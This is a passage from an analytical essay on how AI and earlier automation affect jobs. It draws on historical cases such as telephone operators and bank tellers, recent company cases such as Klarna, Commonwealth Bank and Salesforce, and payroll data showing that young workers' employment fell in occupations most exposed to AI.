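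The Remote Labor Index excludes work that depends on a team, and each project starts afresh. An agent that has worked with the same client for three years remembers a dispute that nobody wrote down, and a nine-hour simulated day is too short for much of that history to build up. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, thinks it comes close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs (Mollick 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*).

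Some omissions in these tests put the AI at a disadvantage. A freelancer can send a draft, learn that the client dislikes the colour and fix it. The agents usually get one attempt, and their scores would probably rise if they could ask questions and use the answers.

Responsibility is harder to test, because nobody suffers if a test answer is wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues came closest to pricing it when they calculated how long an expert would take to let the AI try a task, check the result and redo it if necessary:

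expected time = AI's time + checking time + (1 − w) × time by hand

where w is the share of attempts that are good enough. A person took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to check an AI's version. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a person if nobody checked its work, but only 1.12 times faster once an expert checked it and redid the failures. Among its failures, experts rated about 3 per cent as catastrophic, for example because the product insulted a customer or gave a dangerous diagnosis. The calculation leaves out the cost of such mistakes, which is a good reason for a firm to keep a person checking even when failures are rare.

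That requirement protects some work, but not most of it. If every AI product passed and an expert still spent 109 minutes on each, checking would take 27 per cent of the hours the work used to take. A firm with ten such experts and no extra orders would need about three.

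## Occupations changed or ended by earlier automation

Employers and customers decide what happens to a job once a machine works, so tests of the machine's abilities can't settle the question. There is a long record of such decisions from earlier automation. The most often quoted figure comes from the economist James Bessen of Boston University, whose *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation.

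### One occupation in 271

To count the occupations that had disappeared since 1950, Bessen used IPUMS, a database that matches census categories from different years. Census classifiers merge an occupation into a broader category when it becomes too small, so he looked at every 1950 occupation that had since changed its name or merged with others. Automation explained very few of the disappearances. According to Fox News, citing Quartz, 32 occupations, such as boarding-house keeper, lost their customers, and five, such as telegraph operator, became technologically obsolete.

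The count is accurate, but it misses occupations that shrank greatly without vanishing. A title stays in the census as long as enough people hold it, so an occupation that lost nine-tenths of its workers counts the same as one that doubled. Telephone operators are not counted as lost to automation, although machines took over most of their work. The count also misses some of the effect of technology by classing some losses as obsolescence rather than automation. Telegraph clerks who lost their jobs because people bought telephones were no better off than clerks replaced by machines.

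Bessen argued that complete automation of an occupation must destroy jobs, while partial automation need not. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose, so output must have grown about fiftyfold or more. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen used two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars to show that this kind of growth eventually ends. At first, cheaper goods attracted so many buyers that employment rose with productivity. Once people had about as much as they wanted, further productivity gains reduced employment. Weavers presumably had much the same unlisted skills in both periods, such as hearing that a loom was about to jam, so those skills cannot explain why employment first rose and then fell.

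Even the case of elevator operators gives some support to the claim that displacement reaches only the visible parts of occupations. According to Fox News, inventors had an automatic elevator by 1900, but Americans took another five decades to become comfortable with it. If that is right, operators also reassured passengers, which probably mattered more than working the lever. This reassurance may have protected the occupation for half a century, and it lost its value when passengers stopped being afraid.

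### Operators and the dial

Telephone operators are a harder case for the claim, because field researchers later found skilled, unlisted work in the occupation. In 1920 about 2 per cent of working American women were telephone operators. They connected each local call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next two decades AT&T, which ran most of the network, gave customers dial telephones and installed switches that connected local calls mechanically.

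AT&T introduced mechanical call switching one city at a time, and Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the differences in timing to measure the effects. Lawrence and Lowell, similar mill towns ten miles apart in Massachusetts, changed over in 1924 and 1939. The economists found the dates in company records and thousands of local newspaper articles, then compared 261 smaller cities that had changed over by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that had not. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent immediately after a city changed over and did not recover.

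After the dial arrived, telephone operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and served customers who had no dial. This work was more complex, so companies kept older, more experienced women for it. The share of operators in the telephone industry who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell from 69 per cent in 1920 to 28 per cent in 1940. The industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, by which time 60 per cent of AT&T's telephones had dials. The occupation was larger in 1940 than before the dial arrived because the network had grown so much, so the national total does not show the collapse in hiring of young women.

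Employers knew that operators did more than move plugs. A 1946 report by the Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor, quoted by Feigenbaum and Gross, lists "a stable disposition not easily ruffled by irritable customers" among the qualifications. AT&T did not have to reproduce this quality in its machines, because people who dialled their own calls had no operator to deal with, and most of the tact that local operators had needed went out of use.

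The more skilled unlisted work lasted longer because it was largely part of calls that the switches could not handle. The directory operators whose calls Muller's team analysed in the 1990s were doing the kind of work that mechanical switching had left to people. For several decades, this case fits the claim fairly well, because machines took over the standard part of the job and the part that needed judgement kept some operators employed, though not all. The occupation's later decline shows that this protection was also temporary.

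Splitting the operator's job from the rest of the business was also slow and expensive. AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching with a technology invented in the 1880s. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) attribute the delay to operators' central place in a production system where nearly every other activity depended on how calls were connected. Before a city could switch, the company typically spent two or three years getting regulators' approval, distributing new telephones, and redesigning numbers and directories. The last exchange changed over in 1978. The cost of splitting a bundle can evidently delay automation for decades, although AT&T did eventually pay it.

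### Those who lost the work and those who came later

Feigenbaum and Gross also followed individual operators from one census to the next. Most women changed their surnames when they married, which makes them difficult to trace in census records, so the economists used family trees that amateur genealogists had built online. They followed more than 27,000 operators this way and compared them with working neighbours of similar age and background.

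Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be working as operators, a drop of about a third in the usual chance of staying in the occupation. Many would have left anyway, since turnover reached 40 per cent a year. Operators over 25, who were more likely to have made a career of the work, were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The switch made operators of any age who still had jobs about 10 points more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation than before. Few found other jobs with the telephone company or on private switchboards, so their knowledge of the work was of little use elsewhere.

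The Women's Bureau surveyed 78 telephone operators in two cities a year after they were displaced. The telephone company had rehired 18, and 33 had found work in other industries, mainly in shops, in offices and on private switchboards. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better, and Feigenbaum and Gross find no fall in their employment rate. Among those in work, the share employed as operators fell by about 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 and the share working as typists or secretaries by 0.5. The growth in secretarial work came mostly in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which fits the idea of reinstatement. However, the estimates are only just precise enough to rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operators' jobs, and a 10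 per cent change in wages in either direction could have gone undetected. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, employment did fall after the switch.

AT&T usually raised its rates when a city got dials, citing the cost of the equipment, so lower telephone prices did not create the new jobs, which came from other employers. The operators' unlisted skills played no part in the recovery that the economists measured, although a good telephone manner may have helped someone get a job as a secretary.

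### Cash machines and bank tellers

People who think automation need not destroy jobs often cite bank tellers. Cash machines took over counting and handing out money, yet the number of tellers grew. Bessen's explanation is that branches with cash machines needed fewer tellers and so cost less to run, which led banks to open many more branches. Bessen calculated in 2016 that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers had grown by 2 per cent a year since 2000, much faster than the labour force.

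Teller employment depended heavily on new branches. If, for example, cash machines let a bank run a branch with ten tellers instead of fifteen, the bank must open 50 per cent more branches to employ the same number of tellers, whatever they do besides handling cash. Banks also had other reasons to expand. Bessen notes that bank employment surged from the 1970s to the early 1980s partly because of deregulation, and fell during the savings and loan crisis that followed. The explanation based on cheaper branches is plausible, but it rests on a national trend and lacks the city-by-city comparison that makes the evidence on operators so strong.

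Teller employment has since fallen. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that just over 340,000 teller jobs remain in the United States, nearly 30 per cent fewer than in 2010, and that job adverts for tellers have fallen by almost two-thirds. The institute, which studies the labour market, attributes the decline to digital banking, mobile apps and automation. These figures are hard to compare with Bessen's, which continue past 2010 and convert hours into full-time jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the decline to continue, and projects that the number of tellers will fall by 13 per cent between 2025 and 2035. It still expects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave, so banks can cut many teller jobs by not filling vacancies.

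Mobile banking probably reduced teller jobs where cash machines had not because it removed the reason to visit the branch. A cash machine in the lobby still brought customers within a few feet of a teller, who could explain a charge, notice that an elderly customer seemed to be the victim of a fraud, or suggest a savings account. When customers began paying in cheques by phone, this work became no easier for a machine to do, but tellers had fewer customers to do it for. Much unlisted work depends in this way on a listed task that brings the customer in, so less of it gets done when that task moves elsewhere.

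In August 2026, Schickling (2026), chief economist at the investment firm Vanguard, retold the story of bank tellers and cash machines to counter predictions that jobs are "going away for good". The story fairly counters the prediction that cash machines would end the occupation, but it is an incomplete guide to the long run unless it continues past 2010.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

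Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* compares the tasks of 303 American occupations in 1977 and 2018. The earlier tasks come from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles and the later ones from O\*NET. Because the two inventories use different words for the same work, Autor and Thompson turned each task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in the same occupation in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match there in 1977. File clerks, for example, stopped punching data onto cards and started entering it into computers. About two-thirds of the removed tasks were routine, compared with a sixth of the added ones.

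The economists also had to identify expert tasks, meaning those that take training most people lack. They judged this by the vocabulary of task descriptions. Specialists develop words for things that they discuss often and outsiders rarely do, so a description full of rare words that belong to one field, such as "conduits" for electricians, gets a high score. The measure predicts wages well, but it oddly rates managers' tasks as simple because their descriptions use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

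Accounting clerks and inventory clerks show why the distinction matters. Both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over, and a simple count of exposed tasks would have predicted similar futures for them. Their jobs and pay in fact moved in opposite directions:

| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Real hourly wage in 1980 | Real hourly wage in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
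| Bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over the easier part of an accounting clerk's job, such as recording transactions, and left the problems that take specialised knowledge. Fewer people could do what remained, so the clerks who stayed earned about 39 per cent more. For inventory clerks, computers took over the more expert tasks, such as working out prices, and left counting, stocking and weighing. More people could do the job, and it paid 13 per cent less.

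The same pattern appears across occupations. When the average expertise of an occupation's tasks rose by a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade, its wages rose by nearly 2 per cent and its employment fell by about 5 per cent, relative to other occupations with similar changes in the number of tasks. Someone who looked only at the remaining accounting clerks would see well-paid people doing work that computers could not do, and would miss the half a million jobs that had gone.

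Autor and Thompson's model assumes that demand is elastic, but they acknowledge that employment of accounting clerks may have fallen because firms needed only so much bookkeeping. The clerks' average pay would also rise if firms mostly dismissed the lowest-paid, and Autor and Thompson could not precisely separate that effect from higher pay for those who stayed. The growth of warehouses and online shopping probably created many of the new jobs for inventory clerks.

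The study also inherits the gaps in both inventories. It may count a task as removed only because O\*NET's writers stopped mentioning it, and it misses unlisted work at both dates. For example, a language model that sorted the 1977 tasks classified everything on the bank tellers' list as routine, which suggested that computers could take over all their work, but tellers kept their jobs for decades. Either the list omitted some of their useful work or the model was wrong to classify all of it as routine. In both cases, the list was a poor guide to whether the occupation would survive. It was a better guide for typists, whose tasks the model also classified as entirely routine.

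### Work that passed to customers and colleagues

An airline ticket kiosk does only part of the desk agent's work, and the traveller finds the booking, types in the name and chooses the seat. Bessen doesn't count such kiosks as automation because they change who does the work without necessarily reducing it, and says that self-service may even increase the total. Bessen therefore sees no particular reason to expect self-service to cause major job losses overall. That seems too relaxed, because if travellers do for free what an airline used to pay for, nobody earns a wage for that work.

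Barcode scanners cut the time that cashiers took to check out a customer by 18 to 19 per cent, but cashiers still operated them, and the number of cashiers grew after scanners spread in the 1980s. When customers scan their own goods, the shop can save almost all of the cashier's time on that sale, even though the technology is nearly the same. An exposure score that measures how much faster a machine makes a worker would miss most of this difference.

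The telephone dial moved work from operators to customers. Americans were making more than 65 million calls a day in the 1920s. If each call had taken ten seconds to dial, customers would have been doing about 180,000 hours of work a day, as much as 22,000 operators on eight-hour shifts. Few people would have thought of dialling as work, because they no longer had to wait for an operator. The dial saved the telephone company most of its local operators' wages, but Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that it saved callers less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone.

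Customers who take over a worker's listed tasks do not necessarily take over the unlisted ones. Suppose a small-town telephone operator knew the doctor was out at a farm and rang the farm instead of the surgery. A caller with a dial could ring the surgery faster but had to find the doctor without help. Nobody recorded how often operators did such favours, so there is no way to know how much callers lost. Callers accepted the change, as bank customers accepted cash machines that offered no conversation but worked at midnight.

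Work can also pass to another occupation. Before desktop publishing, a designer drew a page and sent it to a typesetter, who set it in type and sent it back for corrections, sometimes several times. In the 1980s designers began to compose pages themselves on a computer. The number of typesetting jobs fell as graphic design jobs grew. The change also removed much of the articulation work between the two occupations, such as marking up pages and explaining corrections.

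This kind of shift helps to explain Bessen's broader results for 1980 to 2013. Occupations that used computers more grew faster, by about 1.7 per cent a year at the average level of use. But an occupation grew more slowly when other workers in its industry used computers heavily, and allowing for that reduced the net gain to about 0.45 per cent a year. These are correlations, and employers may have bought more computers for growing occupations for other reasons. Still, they suggest that a worker's main competitor may be someone in another occupation with better tools, which a list of the worker's own tasks would not show.

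### How far these cases bear on AI

Past cases are good evidence about what employers and customers do when a machine takes over part of a job. Most of them fit a model by Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025). In this model, a technology that covers all of an occupation's tasks, as automatic switching did for local telephone operators, sharply reduces demand for its workers. If the technology covers only a few tasks, workers shift their time to the others, and demand may fall less or even rise. This reasoning applies to any kind of machine.

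The cases are much weaker evidence about which tasks will be left. A telephone switch could connect a call but could not understand a caller, and a cash machine could not explain a mortgage. People kept that work because each machine had one narrow function, and each new function needed a new machine. A language model can at least attempt to explain a mortgage, answer an enquiry or apologise, and the assistant trained on the best support agents' chats learned some skills that task lists leave out. The long survival of directory operators is therefore weak evidence about how long people will keep such work now that AI can attempt it.

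Autor and Thompson's results also depend on their model's assumption that every occupation keeps some tasks that nobody can automate. They identify four occupations, including telephone operators, whose employment fell so steeply that they fit the model badly. If AI takes over the problem-solving that computers left to accounting clerks, the same reasoning predicts lower pay and easier entry for clerks, the reverse of what happened after 1980. The model no longer applies if AI takes over nearly all of their tasks.

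The speed of automation could also differ. AT&T had to put new telephones in people's homes, whereas a company can connect an AI model to its existing call system without visiting customers. Changing everything that depends on the old arrangement may still take years, as it did for AT&T. Feigenbaum and Gross think local operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most people in occupations at risk today will, because AI affects many kinds of work in different ways and few technologies replace one job so completely.

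Bessen still doubts forecasts that whole jobs will disappear, and told Charter, a publication about work, that they give "a very unrealistic picture" of technology and of human jobs. In 2013 Frey and Osborne judged that 37 occupations, including accountants, could be fully automated with the technology of the time. Three years later, Bessen pointed out that none had been completely automated. But a firm can dismiss most of the people who do a job without automating all of it, as AT&T did in one city after another.

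The recovery in young women's employment after telephone exchanges switched to dial is the most reassuring part of this history, but it may be the hardest to repeat. Operators made up about 2 per cent of young women's jobs in the cities that switched, and the rest of the economy could absorb those who would have become operators. Feigenbaum and Gross compare the share of women's employment at stake with the share of today's workforce who are cashiers or customer service workers, but acknowledge that AI may affect far more people. Many of the young women who could no longer become operators became typists and secretaries, and language models can now do much of that work too.

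## Recent cases of firms and professions using AI

Some employers and professions have several years' experience with software that can hold a conversation or read a scan. Most of the people describing that experience have a stake in what others conclude from it, including chief executives who sell AI, unions, and members of the professions concerned.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought machines would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The college also calls the shortage of radiologists a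 "crisis". It represents radiologists and so has reason to use strong words, but market figures support its claim. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025, and radiologists' average income was $520,000, over 48 per cent more than in 2015.

The explanation closest to the claim about visible work is that radiologists do much more than read scans. A 2012 study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest overseeing examinations, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and checking which scans doctors had ordered. But O\*NET lists such work among radiologists' tasks, including telling referring doctors and patients the results and instructing the staff who take the scans.

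These duties also can't explain a shortage. If software did all the reading and doctors ordered no more scans than they do now, the other duties of ten radiologists would fill 6.4 jobs, a much smaller loss than Hinton expected but still a loss. The figure of 36 per cent for time spent reading images may also be out of date. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and read images almost all day, in which case their other duties would preserve far fewer jobs.

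Software has not taken over most of the reading of scans. A 2024 investigation estimated that 48 per cent of radiologists used AI at all, and in a 2025 survey only 19 per cent of respondents who had started trying or using it reported high success. Most of the models Mousa describes look for a single finding in one type of image. About 60 per cent of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which make up a minority of American scans. A model's performance can drop by up to 20 percentage points on images from another hospital, and one radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Mousa expects newer models that handle many findings to cover more of the work.

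Liability is a separate obstacle that better models won't necessarily remove. The FDA has much stricter requirements for software that works without a doctor. Its makers must show that it will reject blurry or unfamiliar scans. Malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". But the maker of IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images, promises to reimburse clinics for damages if its software makes a mistake, provided they follow the instructions.

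Rising demand best explains why radiologists are busier. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, Vancouver General's radiologists became 27 per cent more productive on plain X-rays and 98 per cent more productive on CT scans within a year. Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured patient in the United States rose 60 per cent, and an ageing population has added to demand since. The evidence supports weak tools and liability as the reasons a person still has to read each scan. Radiologists' other duties matter, but their jobs have not yet had to depend on them.

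In 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* reports his claim and disputes it. Neither is neutral, since Katz's hospitals pay radiologists and AuntMinnie is a radiology news site. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes a narrower claim by David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network north of the city, that AI is right 99.97 per cent of the time on low-risk patients whose scans are essentially normal. However, finding out which scans are normal is a large part of a radiologist's job.

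Radiologists now also have to decide when to trust AI software. Knowable Magazine describes efforts to teach them not to rely on it too much or dismiss it too readily. In a 2004 trial of much more primitive software, breast-screening specialists who saw its prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without prompts found 68 per cent. Many in the first group seemed to assume that a film without a prompt was clear.

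### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats, or 2.3 million conversations, in its first month, according to CX Dive. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told shareholders that the assistant was doing the work of 700 employees. Finextra reports that the company had also shrunk from 5,000 staff to 3,800 in a year by not replacing people who left, and that Siemiatkowski hoped to reach 2,000.

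In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. He said Klarna would again invest in human support. Many people now cite Klarna as the standard example of a company that replaced its staff with AI and regretted it.

Klarna's return to human customer service was limited. The chatbot still handled two-thirds of enquiries, and Klarna told Fortune (2025) that it was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance agents for its outsourcing division. These agents were to work from home, and PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna used through outside firms. The plan was largely to change who did the third of the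 work that people still handled. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 Klarna put the assistant's output at more than 850 full-time agents. That figure measures the amount of work done, not the number of people who lost jobs, some of whom would have been employed by other companies.

It is hard to say what work Klarna had missed. "Quality" could cover a mishandled refund, which falls under O\*NET's listed tasks, as easily as a cold reply to an anxious customer, which doesn't. Klarna wanted the new agents to combine good service with feedback on its products, and recommending product improvements is also on O\*NET's list. Siemiatkowski also wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person, which a longer list of tasks would not have captured because it concerns who does the work.

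California has turned a similar promise into law. From 1 January 2027, customers there will have the right to speak to a human agent within 15 minutes of asking, or at a scheduled time within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. Companies will need human agents however good their software is, but the number will depend on how many customers ask for one.

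### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs from its contact-centre staff of about 2,400 after introducing a "voice bot" to answer calls. A month later it admitted an "error", apologised, and let the 45 choose whether to stay, move to another role or leave with a payment, Information Age reported.

The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* gives the staff's side. The bank had claimed that the bot was reducing the number of calls. Staff said that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and says that managers then admitted they had not allowed for calls continuing to rise for several months. The union was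 celebrating a victory and recruiting members, but *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank also conceded that workloads had increased.

The bank therefore still needed agents to answer calls, the most obvious item on any list of a call-centre agent's tasks. Some of the extra calls may have needed tact or detective work that the bot lacked, but both sides' explanations concern the number of calls. The case is good evidence that managers can badly misjudge how much work software will remove, but it does little to show that unlisted work saved anyone's job.

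Commonwealth Bank kept cutting jobs after the reversal. By September 2026 it had cut more than 1,000 that year by the union's count, over twenty times as many as it had restored, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The bank says more than 500 of the people affected have moved to other roles there. Many of the cuts were in technology teams rather than call centres.

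In November the heads of Australia's four biggest banks faced two days of parliamentary hearings. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reported that, since September 2025, the banks had dismissed or planned to dismiss about 6,000 people. The chair of the committee, Ed Husic, complained as much about work going overseas as about AI. Nobody has published a breakdown that separates the two causes, and an employer can adopt AI and move work overseas at the same time.

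### Salesforce's support staff

Salesforce, an American business software company, made a much larger cut and has not reversed it. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had reduced its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that AI agents had handled 1.5 million conversations and people about as many, with almost the same satisfaction scores. A former employee called Benioff's account a lie and said the AI was not ready.

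Salesforce later denied laying off 4,000 employees. It said it had moved some to other departments, left some posts unfilled and lost other staff through normal turnover, according to *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI* (Bacudo, 2026). The company says it redeployed "hundreds". If both figures are right, most of the 4,000 posts disappeared without anyone moving from them to another job at the company. That is much gentler than mass dismissal, but Salesforce still employs far fewer people in support than before.

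Unlisted skills did help some of those who moved. Salesforce describes a support engineer who took a job renewing customers' contracts. When customers gave technical problems as their reason for wanting to leave, the engineer knew how to fix them or whom to ask. Another former engineer said that such skills "go a little bit unnoticed when support is running smoothly", which is almost exactly how sociologists describe articulation work. Salesforce picked these stories to show how well it had treated its staff, and it sells Agentforce, the product that replaced their old work. Still, they are believable examples of unlisted knowledge keeping people employed, though in a growing part of the company rather than in the support posts, which were cut.

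Reported failures of AI don't fit the claim about visible work very well either. Critics cite a home security company whose Agentforce system was supposed to send every customer a satisfaction survey after each conversation. That task is very easy to write down, but the system sometimes didn't do it. The fix was an ordinary programmed rule that sends the survey automatically.

ServiceNow, a rival software company, reportedly kept its support headcount steady although AI handled 75 per cent of queries. The first company automated broadly similar work but cut nearly half of its support staff. Even a complete list of tasks would not have predicted this difference in staffing.

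### Reasons for cuts, and which cases make the news

Companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down AI's part in job cuts, and outsiders can't easily check what they say. Salesforce wants other firms to buy Agentforce, which passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in May 2026, and critics quoted by Bacudo suspect that talk of replacing staff is partly aimed at investors. When Salesforce cut another 133 jobs in August 2026, its filings with state officials did not mention AI, although Benioff still credited AI for the company's efficiency (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*). Many of the jobs were in engineering, and Stan thinks ordinary restructuring could explain the cuts. The Australian telecoms company Telstra said that its plan to cut more than 500 jobs had nothing to do with its growing use of AI.

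Reversals are also much easier to report than cuts that last. The company announces a reversal and may apologise, and a union may claim victory, but there is usually no announcement when a company leaves a post empty after someone resigns. Suppose 100 companies cut jobs because of AI and 10 of them reverse the decision. If newspapers cover all 10 reversals but only 5 of the other 90 companies, readers will think that two-thirds of such cuts fail, when the true figure is a tenth. Articles also tend to repeat the same few names. Information Age's report on Commonwealth Bank, for example, mentions Klarna and IBM as other companies that had rehired staff.

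Some firms may instead underreport reversals. A company that rehires through a contractor is unlikely to publicize the mistake, especially if its chief executive promised savings. Case reports therefore show that both lasting cuts and reversals happen, but they cannot establish how common each is.

### Translators

Evidence on translators is better because it covers a whole occupation. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app. Where people used it more, translator employment did worse. An analysis using an instrumental variable, a statistical method for separating cause from coincidence, supported the same conclusion. They estimate about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs than there would otherwise have been, mostly because of slower growth rather than dismissals, according to Mindplex's *AI Translation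 Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025). The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' pay relative to the average also began to fall around 2010, and that the number of translators has since begun to fall.

Translators' reports are consistent with this, though people worried about AI are probably more likely to answer surveys about it. In a British survey cited in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), 36 per cent said they had lost work because of AI. The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* reports that in 2024 turnover fell for just over a third of respondents and rose for just under a third. A third of those whose turnover fell blamed AI, or about one in eight of all respondents.

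*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports a survey conducted in the last two months of 2025. Lost work was common, and translators reported doing less translation from scratch and more post-editing (correcting a machine's draft). Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession, 29.4 per cent were considering it because of AI. When asked whether clients had come back after a bad experience with AI, respondents gave mixed answers and many weren't sure, so there was no clear sign of a reversal like Klarna's.

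Only 175 of the association's roughly 2,750 members finished the questionnaire, and almost half of those who reported their years of experience had worked for more than 20. The questionnaire could not reach people who had already left. Of the 48 respondents who could supervise student placements, 13 were no longer willing to and 10 were less willing, so the profession may find it harder to train successors even if demand recovers.

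Translators do plenty of unlisted work. A good one may ask the author what an ambiguous clause means, or notice that a product's name is rude in the other language. This work hasn't protected them as well as radiologists' position has protected radiologists. No law or insurer requires anyone to sign most translations. Just over half of the Quebec respondents were independent, and a client can stop sending texts to a freelancer without dismissing anybody. Garicano, Li and Wu would call this a weak bundle of tasks. Clients who can't read the translation can easily compare prices, but they have trouble noticing what the translator added.

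### What managers count

Managers are in a similar position when they decide on staffing from costs and counts of enquiries.

Suppose 100 agents handle 80,000 enquiries a month. Half are simple and take 5 minutes each, and half are difficult and take 15. A chatbot then settles all the simple ones. The manager sees that the number of enquiries reaching agents has halved, so he or she cuts 50 agents. But the simple enquiries took only a quarter of the agents' time, and the difficult ones still need 75 people. The remaining 50 have to finish each difficult enquiry in 10 minutes instead of 15, or leave a third of them unanswered.

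If the agents hurry, they will probably skip tasks that nobody counts, such as reassuring the customer or checking that the repair worked. The chart will then show difficult enquiries taking a third less time, which looks like an improvement. If customers give up instead, the number of enquiries will eventually fall, which will seem to justify the cut. In either case, the manager was wrong about the work, and the 50 agents have still lost their jobs.

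A firm is more likely to reverse a job cut made after adopting AI when the effects of the lost work show up in a measure it monitors. At Commonwealth Bank, the cuts led to overtime and to team leaders answering phones, but the bank reconsidered only after a union and a tribunal became involved. Klarna's chief executive admitted that he had focused too much on cost and too little on quality, but the company's chatbot kept its share of enquiries.

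Better measurement would prevent some of these mistakes, but it wouldn't save every job. A manager who knew exactly how long agents spent reassuring customers might still decide that reassurance wasn't worth the wages. The claim that displacement reaches only the visible parts of occupations can therefore be right about an agent's job and still predict layoffs poorly.

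## Employment, hiring and freelance data since 2022

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have looked for AI's effect on employment in payroll records, online résumés, job adverts and freelance postings. Payroll records cover millions of workers and do not depend on executives' explanations for job cuts. These data show how many jobs there are much better than company cases do, but they contain far less about the work people do in those jobs.

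### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most discussed study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track the monthly employment of several million workers. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure score. By September 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service, had fallen by 16 per cent relative to the least exposed. Employment of experienced workers remained stable.

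The first version, in August 2025, put the fall at 13 per cent, and the August 2026 revision by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) puts it at 19 per cent. These three numbers do not form a series, because the economists changed the measure. The two earlier figures allow for whatever happened to each firm as a whole, and the latest is simple arithmetic. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three:

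1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.19

On the new measure the gap was already 15 per cent in July 2025, so it widened by about 4 points in eleven months.

People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in the two exposed groups, so the gap amounts to at most slightly more than 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent over the period, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 per cent. Changes in base pay differed little by age or exposure, though ADP's pay figures exclude bonuses and shares.

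Firms reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer. The rate at which young people left their jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Suppose a firm has 100 accountants, 12 of them aged 22 to 25. Each year four turn 26, four older accountants retire and the firm hires four graduates. If it starts hiring three a year instead, after three years it will have 9 young accountants instead of 12, a fall of a quarter, although it has dismissed nobody and still employs 97 accountants.

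Unlisted work may give a manager a reason to keep an employee, but it can't help someone the firm never hired. It may help explain why experienced workers have done better.

### Codified knowledge

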